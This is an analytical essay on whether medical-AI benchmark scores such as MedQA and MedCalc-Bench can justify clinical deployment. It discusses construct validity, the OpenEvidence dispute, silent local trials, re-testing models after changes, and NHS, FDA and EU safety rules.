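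Physicians disagree about harm as well as about answers. A second radiologist independently labelled all 865 options and agreed with the first on 59.8% of the high-risk labels. The first had marked 33% of options as high-risk, so someone who marked none would have agreed 67% of the time. The second radiologist used the label more freely, so the same model could meet a 5% limit under one set of labels and exceed it under the other. If a gate limits high-risk errors, physicians need to agree on the labels before anyone tests a model.

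Physicians could start with the 15 of 200 questions that accounted for nearly half of all high-risk errors when the models received only the question. On one of them, all 34 models missed the reference answer and 33 chose a high-risk option. The models may share a dangerous mistake on a hard question, or the answer key may be wrong. Checking the answers and harm labels for these 15 questions would do more to settle whether a model passes on high-risk errors than checking 15 at random, provided the team also samples questions that the models got right.

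## The safety case for letting a benchmark score decide deployment

A model that passes a benchmark has answered enough questions correctly on one test. Before a hospital lets staff rely on the model, someone has to explain why that result makes it safe for a particular job. In other hazardous fields, engineers do this with a safety case, which consists of a claim that something is safe for a specific use and setting, evidence such as test results and incident records, and an argument that connects the evidence to the claim.

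The British nuclear industry was an early user of safety cases. They spread to North Sea oil after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that each operator identify the hazards of its own installation and show how it controlled them, because an operator could comply with general rules without doing either. Regulations made these safety cases compulsory in 1992.

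### From a passing score to permission

Suppose a hospital wants software that reads a patient's record and calculates creatinine clearance, so that pharmacists can set drug doses at discharge. The language model inside the software scored 97% on a maintained release of MedCalc-Bench, and the whole interval is above the 95% pass mark that the hospital set in advance. To get from that score to permission, the hospital has to assume that:

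1. the reference answers are right
2. the reference answers are current
3. the test measures the task that the software will perform
4. the score holds for this product, with these users and these patients
5. someone repeats the checks when the model or the benchmark changes.

If any of these premises is false, the score does not support the decision. A hospital that is 90% sure of each premise should be only about 59% sure that all five are true, if its doubts are independent (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). In the worst case, the five 10% doubts add up, and it can be only 50% sure.

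Maintenance can fix wrong and outdated answers like those in MedCalc-Bench and AusClinBench. But even a perfect answer key doesn't show that the test measures the right task.

### Whether the test measures the task

*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) borrows its approach from psychology. Psychologists cannot measure depression directly, so they look for several kinds of evidence that a questionnaire's scores reflect it. For a medical benchmark, criterion validity means scores predict an outside result, such as accuracy on real patients. Content validity means the items cover the situations clinicians face. Construct validity originally meant that differences in score reflect differences in the ability the test is meant to measure, but many psychologists now use the term for all of this evidence together.

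The paper tests MedQA against records from a large academic medical centre. For each question, the researchers took the drug or diagnosis in the reference answer and found 10 progress notes that mentioned it in the assessment and plan. They measured how often each model made the right decision on those cases. The last column below is calculated from the other three.

| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases if MedQA answer was right | Real cases if MedQA answer was wrong |
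|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |

The models Alaa and colleagues tested got, on average, 45% of real cases right when they had answered the corresponding MedQA question correctly and 23% when they had missed it. The paper concludes that a right answer on MedQA does little to predict a right decision, because accuracy after a right answer is only slightly higher than overall accuracy. That comparison understates the link, since the overall figure includes the same cases. Some of the gap between 45% and 23% may arise because common conditions are easier in both settings.

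Even so, a model that is right on 45% of real cases is not fit to make the decision alone. MedQA scores also failed to rank the models by their accuracy on real cases. The correlation between the two was about −0.06, though with only seven models the true value could be strongly positive or strongly negative. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, and MedQA was probably easier than the real cases because it supplies answer options. The exam questions are also only loosely matched to the real cases, because a plan can mention a drug without depending on the knowledge that the question tests.

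The two sources differ more clearly in content. Compared with the hospital notes, MedQA has a larger share of questions about diagnosis and a smaller share about treatment, and its case descriptions mention far fewer medical concepts. The exam writer has already selected the details that matter, which a clinician has to search for in a real record.

The hospital's software performs a calculation, so what MedCalc-Bench measures is more relevant. In the original format, a model gets the note and the question but has to supply the formula itself. Adding the formula to the prompt, called open-book prompting, gave Krohn-Grimberghe an even larger gain with a second model.

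| Model | Items | Without the formula | With the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 1,100 | 51.9% | 81.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 275 | 36.0% | 85.5% |

Giving the models the formula removed 61% of GLM-4.6V's errors and 77% of GLM-4.7's. The exact effect of recall is uncertain because both models could run Python. GLM-4.6V may have used Python for arithmetic even without the formula, which would have raised its starting score. GLM-4.7 may have used it more once it had a formula to run, which would have increased its gain.

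Krohn-Grimberghe attributes about 30 percentage points of the benchmark's difficulty to recalling formulas, 5 to 13 to arithmetic and 3 to 5 to extracting values from the note. The extraction figure is low partly because it counts only the errors that a much stronger model still made when given the formula. A model that could not extract values from the notes would fail nearly every item, but a mid-range model's score depends heavily on how many formulas it remembers.

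The hospital's software would have the Cockcroft-Gault equation built in, so the model does not need to remember it. A model that reads records well could fail a test that doesn't supply formulas, and a high overall score could hide a tendency to take creatinine from the wrong visit. Krohn-Grimberghe recommends supplying the formula and scoring the extracted values separately from the result. Those scores would be much better evidence for this use. MedCalc-Bench already stores the values for each test item, but physicians would have to check them as well as the final answers.

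An overall score can also give too much credit for minor points. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, tested three models on five deliberately difficult cases with 184 grading criteria. The models met 32% to 42% of the most heavily weighted ("critical") criteria and 80% to 90% of those with the lowest weight. Five cases are too few to show how common this pattern is, but a deployment gate can guard against it with a separate pass mark for critical criteria.

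Few benchmark developers provide much evidence on these points. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) scored 56 medical benchmarks against MedCheck, a checklist of 46 criteria. A language model proposed the scores, and three language-processing researchers with experience in clinical informatics corrected them.

| Weakness | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No measures against contamination by training data | 49 (88%) |
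| Insufficiently diverse or representative data | 37 (66%) |
| No clear data audit or expert review | 31 (55%) |
| Not aligned with a formal medical standard, such as a diagnosis coding system | 28 (50%) |
| No safety or fairness in the design | 25 (45%) |
| Only one dimension scored, such as accuracy | 19 (34%) |

Some of these weaknesses matter more than others. A calculation benchmark would gain little from adding diagnosis codes, but a lack of expert review undermines every score. The checklist also relies on what developers have published, so a benchmark could meet all 46 criteria and still predict clinical performance poorly.

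### Whether the score holds in use

*Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) is the broadest comparison of benchmark scores with clinical performance. It covers 702 clinical evaluations of 85 models from 168 studies and reports a rank correlation of 0.59 between the two. If both measures follow a bell-shaped distribution, the model with the higher benchmark score also does better clinically in about 71% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

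That is useful for making a shortlist, but a hospital also needs to know how often a model will be wrong, which a correlation between rankings cannot show. The correlation is probably weaker among leading models with nearly equal scores. Of the benchmarks studied, MedQA best predicted clinical performance, but it did not capture communicating with patients, caring for them over time or extracting clinical information, which is what the creatinine software has to do. The benchmarks also correlated more strongly with one another than with clinical performance, so passing a second exam-style test adds less assurance than it might seem to.

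A product can perform very differently from the model inside it. In Epstein's tests of Australian rules, putting the governing rule in the prompt changed a model's score by up to 36 percentage points, and every model given the rule scored at least 90%. But the test supplied the right text, and a product's search might return an old edition or nothing.

The result also depends on the people using the model. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a preregistered randomised trial with 1,298 members of the public. Three models identified the relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenarios. Participants who consulted the same models identified it less than 34.5% of the time, no better than a control group without AI. The models often mentioned the right condition during the conversation, but participants did not use it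 in their final decision.

The trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are all old models by late 2026. Better product design may close some of the gap. Sivanathan and colleagues also describe a randomised study of 13,917 people, in which AI agents that systematically interviewed users about their symptoms before suggesting a diagnosis did better than agents that let the user lead. Their lists of possible diagnoses were more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations.

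Clinicians do not reliably catch a model's mistakes either. One study followed a decision-support system through almost 1,500 patient encounters in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics. The system's advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but it made a harmful recommendation in 7.8% of encounters. Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 59% of those encounters, which is about 4.6% of the total, or nearly 70 patients. Follow-up, however, found no resulting harm.

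According to Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*, the system also corrected clinicians' risky decisions in about 8% of encounters. But clinicians were more likely to adopt harmful recommendations than beneficial ones, which a test of the model alone could not have revealed. If they accepted fewer than 59% of the corrections, fewer than 4.7% of encounters benefited, so the number of patients put at risk could have been close to the number helped.

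Patients in a study can be easier to diagnose than those a product will see in use. In a feasibility study of AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic system, the 100 urgent-care patients took part after staff had screened out emergencies, and a physician supervised every conversation. In a study of autonomous telemedicine, the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the encounters that passed a confidence threshold and 87.0% of those that did not. Sivanathan and colleagues criticise such filters for removing difficult cases. A confidence threshold can be a legitimate safety feature if the product sends the remaining cases to a clinician, but the hospital needs to see the agreement rates both above and below the threshold.

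A test can also make a product look worse than it is. One study reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, underestimated the severity of 52% of emergencies. According to Kucharski, the study required the system to choose one option after a single message. OpenAI repeated the test without that restriction, and the system asked for more information in over 80% of the apparently dangerous cases. Asking is safer than false reassurance, but the patient still has to answer and then get the right advice.

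Trials in ordinary care remain rare. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies that found 19 prospective randomised trials using real-world data. An overview of comparisons between AI and physicians, published with *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), found that most comparisons used simulated cases and did not establish safety in patient care.

A hospital can test a narrow tool without waiting for a trial. It could run the creatinine software on 300 consecutive discharges without showing pharmacists the results, then compare its answers with the values they calculated as usual. If the software made no dangerous errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on its dangerous error rate would be about 1%. The test takes little extra staff time because pharmacists already do the calculations and only disagreements need review. It cannot show how pharmacists will respond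 when they see a wrong answer, so the hospital would still have to monitor early use.

### The OpenEvidence dispute

A dispute in 2026 showed how much the choice of questions and raters can affect a comparison. The preprint *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, December 2025) compared three general models with two tools made for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models did better on a test that combined 1,000 items from MedQA and HealthBench.

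Reviewers for *Nature Medicine* raised serious objections in the published *Peer Review File* (2026). OpenAI had created HealthBench, an OpenAI model graded the answers, and another OpenAI model was among the top scorers. The general models might have seen the public test questions in training. The team had also queried the general models through programming interfaces but typed questions into the clinical tools' websites by hand.

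In response, the team replaced the single grader with a panel of three models and added 100 questions that clinicians had asked a GPT system at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group. Twelve physicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them, and the general models won again. The journal published the study on 12 June 2026.

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It called the benchmarks contaminated and said the authors had asked for access to its system to support a competing in-house product, a conflict of interest they had failed to disclose. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that Eric Oermann, one of the authors, stood by the results and said the team had disclosed its interests as the journal required.

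Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, then reached the opposite result.

| | Published NYU Langone study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' questions | 100, asked of a GPT system | 620, asked of OpenEvidence |
| Physician raters | 12 | 149, matched to questions by specialty |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
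| Result | General models 3.52–3.62 out of 4, OpenEvidence 3.24 | On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 24.7 points |

The source of the questions is a more likely cause of the reversal than newer general models, since doctors may ask each tool the kind of question it handles well. When Feng and colleagues used HealthBench questions instead, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell to 14.1 points. Newer models cannot fully explain the reversal because Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested in both studies, and it came first in one and lost to OpenEvidence in the other, although OpenEvidence may have changed in between.

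The choice of raters may also have affected the results. About half of them had OpenEvidence accounts, and OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among the rest. No author worked for OpenEvidence, but the company helped collect the data and paid the physicians. Longer answers also tended to get better ratings for accuracy, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons.

The physician ratings are the strongest evidence in both studies. Feng and colleagues also had a panel of language models make the same comparisons. The panel's rankings had almost no correlation with the physicians' (−0.07), although model judges generally agreed with the physicians about the best system. The NYU Langone panel graded against a rubric, which may have made it more reliable. Neither study measured what happened to patients. A hospital choosing between these products should collect questions from its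 own clinicians and have its own specialists rate the answers blind.

In September 2026, OpenEvidence announced that its Darwin model had scored 100% on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). Months earlier, the company had dismissed studies that used the same test. Unless the company used a corrected version, a perfect score also means the model matched every wrong answer in the key.

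### Re-checking after a change

A safety case describes one version of a product. By the time *Nature Medicine* published the NYU Langone study, about six months after the preprint, the team had replaced all three general models with newer ones. Vendors can change the model inside clinical software just as quickly, and in Epstein's experience they rarely tell a medical practice which model it is using. The hospital's contract should therefore require the vendor to name the model version and give notice before changing it.

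The checks a hospital has to repeat depend on what changed. A new model needs a new benchmark run and a new silent run on local records. If the vendor changes only the prompt or the way the software searches the record, the model's benchmark score stays the same, but the hospital still has to repeat the silent run. If the maintainers correct the answer key, the hospital has to check whether the model still passes. It should decide in advance what to do with software already in use if a pass becomes a fail or an undecided result.

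### What regulators require

England's National Health Service already requires safety cases for health software under two standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. The standards have a legal basis in the Health and Social Care Act 2012, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Both groups must assess the risks, so a hospital cannot leave risk assessment entirely to the vendor. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer appoints a clinical safety officer and supplies a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log, which records each hazard and how the manufacturer controls it.

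A hazard log makes it easier to see where a benchmark helps. Entries for the creatinine software might include:

| Possible cause of a wrong dose | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Software uses creatinine from an earlier visit | Screen shows the value and its date | Silent run and observation of pharmacists |
| Software applies the equation incorrectly | Fixed code performs the calculation | Code tests against the published equation |
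| Record lacks the patient's weight | Software declines to calculate | Benchmark items with missing values, then the silent run |

The first cause could be dangerous. For the man whose creatinine doubled in six days, using the older value would double his calculated clearance. An overall score of 97% does not show how often the software makes this mistake.

The current versions of both standards date from 2018, before hospitals used large language models. A public consultation on revising them ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, and the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) says the review is meant to take account of AI. The standards already cover later changes to a product. According to a ministerial letter quoted in Digital Health News' *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review*, organisations must manage clinical risk throughout a product's life, including version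 upgrades.

A 2016 US law excludes some decision-support software from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules for medical devices. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves and do not rely primarily on the software. A high benchmark score cannot meet that condition, because it does not show a clinician why the software gave a particular answer.

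For AI products that do count as devices, the FDA can approve planned changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, the tests for each one and the results an update must achieve. If an update stays within the plan and passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. This comes close to letting test results decide deployment, but the tests apply to one product and its intended use, and the FDA has already reviewed the original version.

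The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, to manage risks, provide for human oversight and state each system's accuracy in its instructions. The Act encourages developing benchmarks but does not set a pass mark. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

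None of these regimes accepts a public benchmark score as sufficient grounds for clinical use. A manufacturer can include a score in its evidence, but has to explain which risk it addresses.

### How much a score can justify

The most modest position is to use a maintained benchmark as a filter. Alaa and colleagues expect benchmarks to remain the easiest way to evaluate new models, because most researchers cannot test a model inside a health system. They propose that hospitals check public benchmarks against their own records and publish the results without sharing patient data. Developers could then choose the benchmarks that best predict performance in hospitals like the ones they supply.

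Using a benchmark as a filter saves physician time by rejecting weak models before anyone tests them locally. But the benchmark has to test models the way the product will use them, since a closed-book calculation test would reject models that calculate well when given the formula. The pass mark also has to be low enough that good models still pass if they lose a few points to errors in the answer key.

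Epstein proposes giving benchmarks a formal role in regulation. Australia's medicines regulator allows certain medicines to contain only ingredients from a permitted list. Epstein would similarly treat the model as an ingredient of clinical software and set a minimum accuracy and a maximum rate of confident errors on local rules. Vendors could use any model that met the standard, and regulators would still evaluate the finished product.

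Requiring a minimum benchmark score for deployment would expose weak models that vendors now use without telling their customers. It would also require independently reviewed answers, a body that keeps the questions secret and retests models as rules change, and a threshold set before anyone sees the results. The main difficulty is deciding whether to give models the governing rule during the test. If a regulator withheld it, the standard could exclude a cheap model that performs well in a product with reliable search. If the regulator supplied it, nearly every model might pass, and the standard would not show whether a product can find the right rule. Testing each model with its product's search system would solve this, but the test would then evaluate the product rather than the model alone.

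Sivanathan and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI company Atman Labs, argue that current benchmark evidence is too weak to justify autonomous triage, in which software decides how urgently a patient needs care with little or no involvement from a clinician. They worry most about what patients leave out. In one set of 1,000 simulated headache consultations, researchers cut the available history from complete to 20%. The share of cases that models flagged as lacking enough information for a decision rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. If a patient doesn't mention that the pain peaked within seconds, a model that doesn't check may miss a brain haemorrhage.

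They want developers to test systems on patients whose histories are deliberately incomplete, and to penalise both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals, but missed emergencies more heavily. They would also validate the simulated patients by checking that clinicians find them realistic, that dangerous conditions occur among them as often as in real life, and that results predict performance with real patients. Until then, they would treat success in simulation as a hurdle to clear before further testing.

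These positions concern different uses, so they conflict less than they seem to. If the screen shows the creatinine value and its date, and a pharmacist sets the dose, the hospital could build a reasonable safety case from an open-book benchmark, a silent run on its own records and monitoring of early use. Autonomous triage needs evidence from real patients, including those with emergencies, because no clinician is there to ask a question the software missed.
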